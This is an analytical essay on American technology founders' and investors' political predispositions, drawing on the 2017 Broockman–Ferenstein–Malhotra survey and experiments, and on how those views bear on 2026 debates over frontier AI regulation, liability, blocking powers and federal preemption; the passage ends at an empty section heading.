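# The politics of technology founders and investors, and how it bears on AI regulation

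## Founders, investors and the AI rules they argue about

American technology founders and their investors hold a growing share of the country's largest fortunes and have considerable influence over its politics. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, report that the share of the 400 richest Americans who made their money mainly in technology tripled over several decades. Their influence comes from more than money. In 2012 Google, Wikipedia and other internet companies asked their visitors to contact Congress about the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have made the companies liable for hosting material that infringed copyright, and support for the bill collapsed. The same industry now argues over rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and over catastrophic risk,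 the chance that misuse or loss of control of such models causes mass death or even human extinction.

Technology founders often combine views that don't usually go together in American politics. In a 2017 survey, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra found that many favour higher taxes on people as rich as themselves. Many of the same people oppose rules on how companies hire, set prices or design products. The combination looks even odder on AI, where some industry leaders describe the technology as a threat to humanity's existence and then fight laws that would regulate it.

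A questionnaire can overstate support for a tax, because agreeing with one commits the respondent to nothing. When San Francisco voted in 2018 on Proposition C, a tax on the city's biggest companies to fight homelessness, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, campaigned for it and said he was the only chief executive who supported it. Quartz's *Silicon Valley is a political force, or five of them*, a 2019 map of the industry's political camps, quotes the remark and adds that other companies gave millions to the cause after the measure passed.

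By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI laboratories were asking for regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all sought more government oversight, and that President Trump led the opposition to it. Yet xAI had sued two states over their AI laws that year. In April, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*, it sued to stop Colorado from enforcing a law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and loans. In July, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026), it sued Minnesota over a ban on software that makes nude images out of ordinary photographs. Neither law was about extinction. A person can believe that AI may kill everyone and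 still object to Colorado telling a company how its chatbot should treat questions of diversity, which is how xAI described the law. Those views conflict only if the disputed rule would plausibly reduce the danger.

For years the common explanation was that Silicon Valley is libertarian. The best-known source of that impression is *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), an essay that described a fusion of San Francisco's hippie bohemianism with the hi-tech industry's commercial zeal, and a belief that government should leave entrepreneurs alone. It was a polemic written without fieldwork. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron were too busy setting up a master's course in London to do their own research in the Bay Area, so they worked from books, magazines and the internet. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 reply in American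 Affairs, argues that the industry has since split into many subcultures, from effective altruists, who take a utilitarian approach to charity and tend to cooperate with government, to people who want to found new countries online.

### The people behind the name "Silicon Valley"

Sorting people by position in the industry is more useful here than sorting them by subculture, because position determines how much a rule would burden them.

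A founder, or technology entrepreneur, started or runs a technology company. Broockman and colleagues drew their sample from people listed as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a database of the industry. They did not sample investors, so their findings do not necessarily apply to venture capitalists, who put money into many start-ups and profit if a few of them grow very large. A founder's fortune is usually in one company, whereas an investor with shares in two competitors may be no worse off if a rule ruins one and helps the other. A rule that slows the whole field, however, hurts the investor's entire portfolio. Nine firms raised nearly half of all the capital that US venture funds raised in 2024, according to American Affairs, so a few partners can speak for much of that money.

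The heads of AI laboratories are often founders too, but there are only a handful of them, and rules on frontier AI affect their companies first. Several bills identify those companies by whether they train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A founder who sells an app built on another company's model is far below that threshold. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, and its allies still argue that rules on AI development would hurt start-ups, which they call "Little Tech".

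Researchers, who design and study the models in companies or at universities, are another separate group. Some hold shares in their employer, while others have no stake in any AI lab. The politics of the industry's other employees can conflict with those of their bosses. Google's staff pressed the company to give up a Defense Department contract for AI that interprets video. A former Obama official told Quartz that technology companies often answered that they would have to see what their engineers thought, which he had never heard from a telephone company.

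People also move between these roles. In 2019 Quartz listed Altman as an investor, an entrepreneur and the chairman of Y Combinator, a fund for start-ups. By 2026 he was speaking for OpenAI.

### Predispositions, interests and beliefs about risk

A predisposition is a lasting value or attitude, such as trust in markets, that shapes a person's views on many policies. Broockman and colleagues took the idea from research on ordinary voters, whose opinions rest partly on values that endure through adulthood. They reason that these values also guide people's choice of career, so an industry attracts people who resemble one another, and that shared experience at work may make them more alike. Each predisposition bears on its own set of issues, so a person can consistently be liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Authoritarianism, meaning a wish to punish people who depart from established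 norms, goes with conservative views on abortion and gay rights. If an industry draws people who trust markets and are not very authoritarian, one should expect them to be liberal on social questions and conservative on regulation.

Neil Malhotra, who co-wrote a study of technology founders' politics, told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that the founders' approach is to let markets operate and redistribute income afterwards. A tax takes part of the proceeds but leaves the founder free to run the business, while a rule about what the business may sell, or when, limits that freedom. On that reading, founders can consistently support high taxes and oppose regulation.

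An interest is what a policy would cost or earn the person who takes a position on it. It depends on what that person owns, so it changes when their holdings do. It can favor regulation, since a large company gains from a rule that it can afford to follow and a smaller rival cannot. In practice, interests and predispositions are hard to tell apart. At a 2017 conference, according to Quartz, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson called regulation bad and then said that rolling it back would be good for technology companies. He also said that he would willingly bear the cost of good oversight. Listeners could not have known how much of this came from conviction and how much from his investments.

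Broockman and colleagues say that values can influence even people with a strong interest on the other side when acting on principle is satisfying in itself and one person's choice is unlikely to affect the outcome. That condition holds for a founder answering a survey, but not for the head of a laboratory lobbying over a bill that covers only a few companies, because that lobbying may well determine what the bill contains. Values might therefore show up more clearly in surveys, and interests in legislative fights.

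A belief about risk is an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. It is about a matter of fact, so a bad enough accident could change it within a week, and two people with opposite politics and unequal wealth can share it. But a high estimate doesn't lead someone to support a rule unless they also believe that the rule, as governments would write and enforce it, would make catastrophe less likely. Someone who thinks the risk is high but doubts that regulation would reduce it can consistently oppose regulation. Values may also matter here, because a person's general trust in government is likely to affect whether they think a rule would work.

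### Transparency, liability, prior approval and preemption

"AI regulation" covers measures that differ a good deal in when the state steps in and how much it leaves to the company.

A transparency rule requires a developer to publish safety plans or report incidents, but lets the developer decide whether to release a model. Even this kind of rule can meet strong resistance, as Utah's 2026 bill HB 286 did. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill applied to developers that train models above the 10^26 threshold. It placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House said it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Utah Senate. California does have a transparency law, SB 53, which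 followed the governor's veto of a more demanding bill, SB 1047.

Liability law lets people sue a company after it harms them by falling short of a legal standard of conduct. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms, which in ordinary law means an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A firm under such a duty chooses its own precautions and pays damages if a court later finds them inadequate. This arrangement is weak against catastrophic risk because no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

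A prior-approval rule forbids training or release until a test has been done, a licence granted or a safety finding made. American law treats new medicines this way. The manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and any delay by the regulator keeps the product off the market.

A power to block a model is milder than licensing, because the developer may release the model unless the government acts. A founder could therefore accept a blocking power and still reject licensing. The Senate draft contained such a power, and Anthropic has proposed a narrow version in a draft bill that it pitched to lawmakers in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk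 of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

A plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would combine mandatory incident reports and liability rules with government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

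Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, determines who may write the rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November 2026 Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed changing that clause to a "floor", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

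A person's position on preemption reveals little without knowing what federal law they want in place of state laws, since one supporter may want a strict national rule and another no rule at all. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate in which Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, said that preemption for its own sake was not really the objective and that companies needed one national standard. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, opposed broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

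### What each explanation predicts

Values, interests or beliefs about risk could each explain where founders and investors stand on AI rules. If the explanation is values, they oppose the rules because of predispositions they would hold whatever they owned. They should then object less to disclosure than to prior approval, because disclosure leaves the decision with the company and gives buyers information. If it is interests, their positions depend on what a rule would cost or earn them. If it is beliefs about risk, their positions depend on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

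| Explanation | Expected position on AI rules | What should change the position | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Opposition to prior approval whatever the person owns; more tolerance for disclosure duties and redistribution | Very little; it should outlast the sale of a company | A reversal as soon as the person's holdings change |
| Interest | Opposition to rules that cost the person's company money; support for rules that burden its rivals more | A change in the company's exposure, such as growth past a legal threshold | Strong opposition from people whom the rule would not affect |
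| Risk belief | Support for strict rules, including prior approval, from people with a high estimate of catastrophe; opposition from people with a low one | New evidence about the danger | People with high estimates who fight rules aimed at catastrophe |

Most individual acts fit more than one explanation. In its complaint against Colorado, xAI appealed to free speech, which fits the values explanation. But the law would also have imposed disclosure and risk-mitigation duties on developers, which fits the interest explanation. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

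Anthropic's draft is also ambiguous evidence of the company's motives. A company whose chief executive fears that AI agents could take control of the internet would probably ask for a power to block dangerous models. A company that wanted to limit its own exposure might also ask for one if the trigger was narrow and federal law overrode some of the state laws it now has to follow. CNA reports that the draft has both features. The two motives would lead to different positions on a rule that was very expensive for the company and gave it no advantage over its competitors.

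## What technology founders believe: the 2017 survey

Testing the values explanation requires a measure of founders' values, and the public statements of a few billionaires are a poor one. For a long time scholars had little else. Broockman and colleagues point out that ordinary opinion polls reach very few rich people. One well-known study counted a family as wealthy if it made more than $146,000 a year. Another interviewed 83 wealthy people around Chicago and found them generally very conservative, but that was too small a sample to compare industries. Malhotra told Stanford Graduate School of Business that he would have loved to go back and ask railroad executives how they changed policymaking before the Gilded Age. Surveying technology founders let him question an elite while its influence was still growing.

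### The people who answered

The researchers started from a random sample of 8,499 people whom Crunchbase listed as founders or chief executives in 2013. They tested questions on small groups from this list, then registered a pre-analysis plan, which sets out predictions and tests before the data are collected. In the last week of February 2017 they sent the final survey to 4,245 people who had not taken part before, and 691 (16%) answered. They excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, which left a sample of 603.

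In their plan, Broockman and colleagues sorted the survey questions by topic before seeing the answers. This guards against grouping the conservative answers under "regulation" and the liberal ones under "redistribution" afterward, which would make founders seem conservative on one topic and liberal on the other. The researchers also predicted in advance that founders would want the government to tax the wealthy without tightly regulating business, and that founders would reject a statement of libertarian philosophy.

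The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded a company of about 100 employees and still ran it. The companies had raised an average of $28.3 million each. The researchers say only that the median was well over $1 million, so a few large companies probably account for much of that average. 35% of the respondents were in California, so "Silicon Valley" is a loose name for the group.

The researchers surveyed two other groups during the same week so that every group would be reacting to the same news. They wrote to 16,400 party donors with no recorded gift to the other party since 1978. Half of these donors were among the top 1% of givers to their party, and 1,152 of those contacted responded. A commercial survey firm recruited the other group, 1,636 members of the public, using quotas for education, gender, race and party. About 70 of them said they were millionaires.

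### Four scores between 0 and 1

The researchers gave each person a score from 0 to 1 in four areas of policy. They rescaled every answer so that the most conservative option counted as 0 and the most liberal as 1, then averaged the answers in each area, ignoring any question that the person skipped or answered with "don't know". For example, someone who strongly supports same-sex marriage (1), wants gun control (1), favors the death penalty (0) and regards abortion as a matter of personal choice (1) scores 0.75 on social issues.

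Those four questions make up the whole social scale. The globalism scale covers free trade agreements, immigration, attention to problems overseas, and the choice between protecting American jobs and raising living standards abroad. The redistribution questions cover universal health care, federal spending on the poor, programs that benefit only the poorest, and taxes on incomes above $250,000 and above $1 million.

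The regulation scale has seven questions. Two are general: whether it is too hard to fire workers, and whether government regulation of business does more harm than good. The other five are about technology: whether to regulate Uber like taxis, whether to treat gig workers like regular employees, and whether to have more or less regulation of drones, self-driving cars and how internet companies handle data. An industry acting only out of self-interest would also score low on this scale. Experiments in the same paper address this objection.

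The table gives the average scores, worked out from the paper's regression results. A higher number always means a more liberal answer.

| Group | Social issues | Globalism | Redistribution | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Democratic donors | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Democrats in the public | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Millionaires in the public | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
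| Republicans in the public | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Republican donors | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

In the first three areas, founders score like Democrats. Their score for supporting regulation is only 0.05 above that of Republican donors and 0.15 below that of ordinary Republicans. Founders who call themselves Democrats are a little more liberal than other founders, but they also support regulation less than other Democrats do.

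Broockman and colleagues describe founders as similar to Democratic donors on redistribution and as liberal as those donors on social issues, but their figures show gaps of 0.13 on redistribution and 0.08 on social issues. Founders support redistribution as much as ordinary Democratic voters do, which is still far more than most people expect of a group made up largely of millionaires.

### Taxes, health care and firing workers

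Of the founders surveyed, 75.2% supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8% supported Donald Trump. They largely agreed on social issues: 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% favored gun control and 79% regarded abortion as a personal choice. Most also supported free trade agreements (87%) and more immigration (56%). Fewer than half (44%) said the country should improve living standards overseas even if some Americans lost their jobs, a view few politicians of either party would express.

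On taxes, 83% of founders expressed some support for taxing incomes above $1 million, and 76% for taxing those above $250,000. Broockman and colleagues call this support for increasing such taxes, but they asked respondents how much they supported "raising tax money through" income taxes on high earners. A founder who was content with existing rates could say yes to that. The questions also covered only taxes on income, not on capital gains or wealth, although a founder's fortune is mostly in shares.

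The health care question is better evidence because it included a tradeoff. Most founders (82%) agreed, most of them strongly, that the government should make sure every American has coverage even if that meant raising taxes. On federal spending for the poor, 59% wanted more and only 6% wanted less.

On employment, however, 82% of the founders said that it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should get out of the way. About 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors and 33% of Democrats in the general public. And 70% thought ride-hailing services such as Uber should not have to follow the same rules as taxis.

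The question about firing offered only two answers, "too hard" and "too easy", each with a short argument attached. People who thought the law was about right had to choose one, so the 82% probably overstates how many founders wanted a change. But Democratic donors and voters faced the same choice, and founders were 50 percentage points more likely than they were to pick "too hard". The wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

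Founders also care less about equality than their support for redistribution might suggest. *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, a commentary Ferenstein wrote for Brookings, reports that 80% put economic growth ahead of equal incomes. Even among founders who identify as Democrats, 77% chose growth, according to Broockman and colleagues, twice the share among Democratic donors. Founders seem to want the poor to have more and not to mind how much the rich have.

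### Redistribute, but don't regulate tightly

One question combined the two economic issues by asking respondents which of four statements was closest to their own view. The statements covered the four combinations of regulating business tightly or not and taxing the wealthy to fund social programs or not.

| Group | Regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | Don't regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | Don't regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy |
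|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |

Among founders, 60.1% chose redistribution without tight regulation, a far higher share than in any other group in the table. Another 19.3% wanted neither and 17.9% wanted both, so in total 79.4% opposed tight regulation and 78.0% favored redistribution.

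Founders' views on redistribution and regulation may be largely unrelated. If they were entirely unrelated, 61.9% of founders (79.4% of 78.0%) would hold both majority views, close to the 60.1% the survey found. The overlap need not reflect a distinct ideology in which the two positions support each other. Among founders who favor redistribution, 77% oppose tight regulation, compared with 87% of those who reject redistribution. A legislator who knows that a founder would pay more tax can therefore infer very little about whether that founder will accept a rule.

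Founders also differ more from Republican donors here than they do on the regulation scale. Among Republican donors, 95.6% opposed tight regulation, while about one in five founders supported it.

The word "tightly" is also ambiguous. A founder could accept a duty to publish safety plans, reject a licensing regime, and still sincerely say that government should not regulate business tightly. The 79.4% is therefore an upper limit on how many founders object to regulation in general, and it doesn't show which kinds they would tolerate.

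The choice of comparison groups makes founders stand out more. Donors who have given to only one party for decades probably support its whole program, so almost any occupational group's views would look mixed by comparison. Millionaires in the public are a fairer comparison, and 30.3% of them chose redistribution without tight regulation. That group had only about 70 people, so the figure could be off by 11 points either way, but it would still be far below the founders' 60.1%.

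### Are they libertarians?

To test whether founders are libertarian, as they are often called, the researchers used a statement from the Chicago study. It describes a society in which the government provides only defense and police, so that people are free to earn whatever they can. Among founders, 23.5% agreed with it, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and 5.1% of Democratic donors.

The public's answers are harder to interpret. Among ordinary Democrats, 43.8% agreed with the statement, but 90.1% wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programs, so many must have contradicted themselves. Perhaps they liked the idea of being left alone and did not consider what a government limited to soldiers and police would have to abolish. Donors follow politics closely and are less likely to give contradictory answers, so they are the better benchmark. Founders are much closer to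 Democratic donors than to Republican donors.

The statement is also extreme. A person can reject it because they want public schools and health care, and still believe that government interferes far too much with business. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) interprets the finding to mean that over 75% of founders "explicitly rejected libertarian ideology". One question about a minimal state is limited evidence for that claim, although pilot surveys also found very few founders who called themselves libertarians.

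Malhotra calls this combination of views "liberal-tarianism", a variant of the word in the title of Gelfand's 2020 article. The term is useful if one remembers that its second half refers only to regulation. A reader who commented on Malhotra's post thought the term flattered founders and called them, at best, libertarians who are willing to pay their taxes. The reader also objected that the industry's most vocal figures never campaign for higher top tax rates. Malhotra and the reader may both be right, since the survey describes the typical founder, who is not often a public figure.

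Broockman and colleagues found that founders differ from party donors and from rich people in general. Their data can't show whether founders also differ from the people who run most large public companies, because they surveyed no executives in banking, oil or retail, and they knew of no representative survey of the elite in any other industry. This matters for AI policy because, if most executives hold the same views as founders, there is nothing peculiar to technology for the values explanation to explain.

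### Faith in progress

Accounts of the industry usually also describe a confidence that technology will solve social problems. None of the four scales measures this confidence, and most of the evidence for it comes from Ferenstein, who reported on the industry for the news site TechCrunch before working with the two political scientists.

In 2015 Ferenstein surveyed 129 founders and executives, whom he had also reached through Crunchbase, and described the results in *Silicon Valley's new politics of optimism, radical idealism and bizarre loyalties* (The Guardian, 2015). He also questioned 595 other Americans, according to the transcript of a talk at Brookings (2016). When he asked the founders whether there are any problems that great education alone can't solve, nearly all replied that education could solve all or most problems, from violence to political partisanship. They were just as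 sure that negotiation could settle disputes, even between military enemies. Ferenstein concluded that founders believe change is inherently progressive and see no real conflict between the major groups in society. He wrote that they want government to invest in citizens rather than protect them from capitalism.

These answers suggest a remarkable faith in information and reasoned discussion. But the questions were about schooling and diplomacy, and the article gives no percentages for either. Ferenstein relies on quotations to extend the point to technology. The investor Marc Andreessen calls himself perhaps the most optimistic person he knows, and Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, attributes to hackers the belief that many of the world's problems are "information inefficiencies". These quotations are good evidence of the two men's own opinions, but not of how widely others share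 them.

New Geography's *The Silicon Valley Mindset* mentions another of his articles, in City Journal, for which he surveyed 147 founders, including a few billionaires, from the same database.

After the 2017 survey, Ferenstein drew on interviews with dozens of founders to argue, in the Brookings commentary, that "radical optimism" about the future is the core belief behind founders' politics. In his account, founders expect growth to raise everyone's living standards, as when phones that only the wealthy once owned became common. They therefore oppose whatever slows growth, including unions that protect bad teachers, and support public spending on education and research because it speeds up innovation. He thought it less likely that technology leaders are simply opportunists who oppose policies that cost them money.

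The argument is coherent, but the survey can't confirm it, because nobody asked the 603 founders how optimistic they were. A founder who wasn't optimistic but trusted markets more than officials could have given the same answers on unions, firing and growth. He also says founders are unusually concerned about the gap between rich and poor, because 21% of them named it as an important issue, against 19% of Democrats. Those numbers match a pilot survey of 53 founders, for which Broockman and colleagues put the typical standard error at about five points, so the two-point difference is no evidence that founders are more concerned than Democrats.

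In the same pilot, founders could name up to three issues as extremely important to them, and 45% named education, 38% the environment and 13% taxes. The public named taxes slightly more often, at 16%.

If founders are this optimistic, it could affect how they judge AI. A person who assumes that change is usually for the better will probably want more evidence before fearing a new technology. Optimists can still allow for serious harm. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, told Ferenstein that the world could "absolutely" have a bad 20 years, and that working towards progress would still make the future better than the present. That attitude makes sense for a recession or a wave of job losses, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no later progress to make up for it.

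### The founders who are missing

About 84% of the people the researchers contacted did not reply. Those who did mostly resembled the full list in funding, location, gender and ethnicity, but 2.2% of American respondents' companies had shut down, compared with 9.5% of companies on the full list. The gap is probably due to old email addresses, and Broockman and colleagues say it tilts the sample towards successful people.

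But the sample also has too few founders whose companies had gone public or been acquired. On the full list, 16.0% of companies had done so, compared with 5.2% among American respondents. Founders who have sold a company are often the richest. The researchers reweighted their sample to match the full list, and the results barely changed. Reweighting can correct the proportions, but it assumes that the few such founders who replied hold similar views to those who did not.

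The shortage makes the values explanation of founders' motives hard to test. The obvious test would compare founders who have sold their companies with those who still own them, but 5.2% of the 603 respondents is about 30 people, too few for that comparison.

Not everyone finished the survey. The comparison between founders and millionaires in the public sample included 538 people for the regulation scale and 455 for social issues, which came later in the questionnaire. Subtracting the 70 or so millionaires leaves roughly 470 founders for regulation and 385 for social issues. With samples of this size, the margin of error for a percentage is about five points, far smaller than gaps of 40 or 50.

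A more serious limit is that the survey represents only part of the industry. A founder with about 100 employees is closer to the founders of Little Tech start-ups than to the head of a frontier AI laboratory. The list dates from 2013, before OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, so nobody is in the sample as a founder of those companies. The sample also has no investors, so the survey can't show whether the venture capitalists who speak for Little Tech share its founders' views on taxes.

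None of the questions was about AI itself. The closest were about drones and self-driving cars, and respondents could say only whether regulation should increase, decrease or stay the same. A founder who wanted more regulation of self-driving cars might have meant crash reports or a government licence for every car model, and the answer would not show which.

The survey is also more than nine years old. At the time, most of the Democratic donors expected technology entrepreneurs to gain influence in their party, and almost none expected them to lose it. By 2023 Malhotra thought that the industry fitted neither party well and would have to exert its influence from outside. He cited hostility between technology companies and the Biden administration, including the government's antitrust suit against Google. He also guessed, though he said he had no survey evidence for this, that technology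 elites had moved to the right on matters other than regulation, such as Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates, racial equity and free speech. His list does not include taxes or health care, so even if he is right, founders may still be as willing to redistribute as they were in 2017, and as unwilling to accept tight regulation.

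## Values or self-interest: the experiments and comparisons

A founder who opposes taxi rules for Uber may believe in free markets, or may not want their own company to be regulated next. The regulation scale can't separate these motives, so Broockman and colleagues looked for cases where they would lead to different answers. Founders who generally trust markets should also object to regulating businesses that sell flowers or lend money, while those who only want to protect their own industry should not. The researchers also surveyed students, who had no company to protect.

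Broockman and colleagues also checked simpler explanations, such as founders' differences from the public in education, income, age and gender. After adjusting for all four, founders' opposition to regulation was still 0.20 points above that of ordinary Democrats on the 0-to-1 scale, down from 0.24, and 0.23 points above that of Democratic donors, down from 0.29. These traits account for about a fifth of the gap. Comparing founders only with Democrats in the same zip code gave a difference of 0.25, but this estimate was much less precise, probably because few zip codes contained both.

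### Four predispositions

In their pre-analysis plan, the researchers matched each policy area with one predisposition. They expected people low in authoritarianism to hold liberal social views, people with a cosmopolitan outlook to support trade and immigration, and people with a favorable view of markets and entrepreneurs to oppose regulation. They expected people low in racial resentment to support redistribution, because earlier research had found that Americans' views on social spending depend heavily on what they think of the minorities they see as its beneficiaries.

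The questions mostly avoided policy. The researchers measured authoritarianism by asking which qualities matter more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance, curiosity or good manners. They measured cosmopolitanism by asking whether people considered themselves citizens of the world, held a passport, had traveled abroad, and had eaten sushi or gone to an Indian restaurant. They measured racial resentment with two statements, that black Americans have gotten less than they deserve and that black Americans could be as well off as whites if they tried harder. They measured the fourth predisposition with one statement, that entrepreneurs "get too much credit" and that ordinary hard-working people are the backbone of the country.

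The table gives the average scores, calculated from the paper's regressions. A higher score means views that are less authoritarian, more cosmopolitan, less racially resentful or more favorable to entrepreneurs.

| Group | Low authoritarianism | Cosmopolitanism | Low racial resentment | Favorable view of entrepreneurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Democratic donors | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
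| Democrats in the public | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Republicans in the public | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Republican donors | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Founders resemble Democratic donors on authoritarianism and Republican donors on entrepreneurs, as the theory requires. The cosmopolitanism result is weaker, partly because a person can own a passport and still want less immigration. Founders scored no higher than Republican donors, who can also afford to travel, though they scored higher than every other group after the researchers adjusted for demographics.

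Founders' favorable view of entrepreneurs, as the survey measured it, explains little of their opposition to regulation. Among the public, people at the favorable end of that question scored only 0.10 higher on opposition to regulation than people at the other end. Founders are 0.25 points more favorable to entrepreneurs than ordinary Democrats, so one would expect them to be about 0.025 points more opposed to regulation. The actual gap between the two groups is 0.24. Another table in the appendix gives a stronger link for the same question, 0.25, but even that would account for only about a quarter of the gap. Ordinary Republicans are warier of regulation than ordinary Democrats, yet the two groups have the same score on entrepreneurs. A single question is a rough measure, and a better one would probably explain more.

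Founders also doubt that government runs programs for the poor well. Asked whether it generally does a good job, they averaged 2.19 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), compared with 2.83 for Democratic donors and 2.36 for ordinary Democrats. Founders somewhat preferred that private organizations run publicly funded programs, while Democratic donors strongly preferred that the government run them. This helps explain how founders can support spending on the poor but distrust the agencies that do it.

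### Flowers and Uber rides

Uber charges more when many people want rides, a practice known as surge pricing. The researchers asked a random half of each sample whether it is fair for Uber to raise its prices on a holiday. They asked the other half the same question about florists, because the principle is the same but founders have no stake in what florists charge. Shiller, Boycko and Korobov wrote the florist question in 1990 to compare Soviet and American attitudes to markets.

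| Group | Uber's higher prices are fair | Florists' higher prices are fair |
|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 93% | 96% |
| Republican donors | 79% | 95% |
| Democratic donors | 65% | 79% |
| Republicans in the public | 51% | 42% |
| Democrats in the public | 43% | 38% |

Nearly all the founders sided with the florists, though founders who cared only about their own industry would have had no reason to. Among the public, 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans called the florists' prices unfair. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, the researchers conclude that the technology elite, like ordinary voters, "don't just vote their pocket books". The flower question supports that modest claim well.

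The comparison between Uber and florists is less useful for finding out whether self-interest plays a part. Because 96% of founders approve of florists, their approval of Uber could hardly be much higher. Donors in both parties approved of Uber about 15 points less than of florists, while founders approved of it only 3 points less. The founders' smaller gap may reflect loyalty to a technology company, but this is weak evidence because ordinary voters approved of Uber slightly more than of florists.

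People outside technology share this view of prices. Republican donors accepted the florists' prices as often as founders did, and most Democratic donors accepted them too. Perhaps most people who have run a business or studied economics would. Broockman told PsyPost (*Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians*, 2018) that "more work remains to be done" on elites in other industries.

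The researchers used a similar design for labor unions. They asked some founders about unions in private companies and others about unions of government employees, with whom founders do not have to bargain. In the first group, 76% wanted the unions to have less influence, compared with 72% in the second. As taxpayers, founders have some interest in what public employees earn, but much less than they have in their own payroll.

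People can think a price is unfair without wanting a law against it, and high flower prices don't injure anyone. To learn what founders think of regulating riskier businesses, the researchers had to ask about specific ones.

### When the question names an industry

Pollsters often ask whether people agree that government regulation of business does more harm than good. Broockman and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of this question that referred to "business", "the technology industry", "the financial industry (such as banks)" or "the pharmaceutical industry". Answers ran from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement that regulation does more harm than good. The averages below are sums of the coefficients in the paper's table.

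| Group | Business in general | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |
| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |

According to the article's text, naming technology raised founders' agreement by 0.3 points to 2.7, but the table implies 2.89. The table's figure is more likely to be right, since founders started at 2.61.

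The researchers focus on how much each group's agreement changed. Naming technology raised agreement by 0.28 points among founders, 0.19 among ordinary Democrats and 0.46 among Democratic donors. People with no stake in the industry reacted much as founders did, so the rise among founders need not come from self-interest.

The levels of hostility to regulation fit the values explanation less well. With no industry named, founders were no more hostile than ordinary Democrats (2.61 against 2.58), and they were less hostile to regulating banks (by 0.27) and drug companies (by 0.24). These two gaps are imprecise because about 110 founders answered each version, though each gap is more than twice the standard error that the table's figures suggest. The pre-analysis plan had predicted that founders would be generally less supportive of regulation than Democrats on this question, but this was true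 only in comparison with Democratic donors.

Founders' answers also depended more on the industry than those of ordinary Democrats, with a difference of 0.78 points between technology and finance, twice as large as the Democrats'. A general dislike of regulation should produce similar answers for every industry. Self-interest could explain part of the pattern, because some start-ups compete with banks, and employers who pay for health insurance have reason to want drug companies regulated. But Democratic donors' answers varied just as much, and few donors are likely to share those interests. Many people in both groups may have thought that banks and drug companies can do more damage than software companies.

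### Six industries side by side

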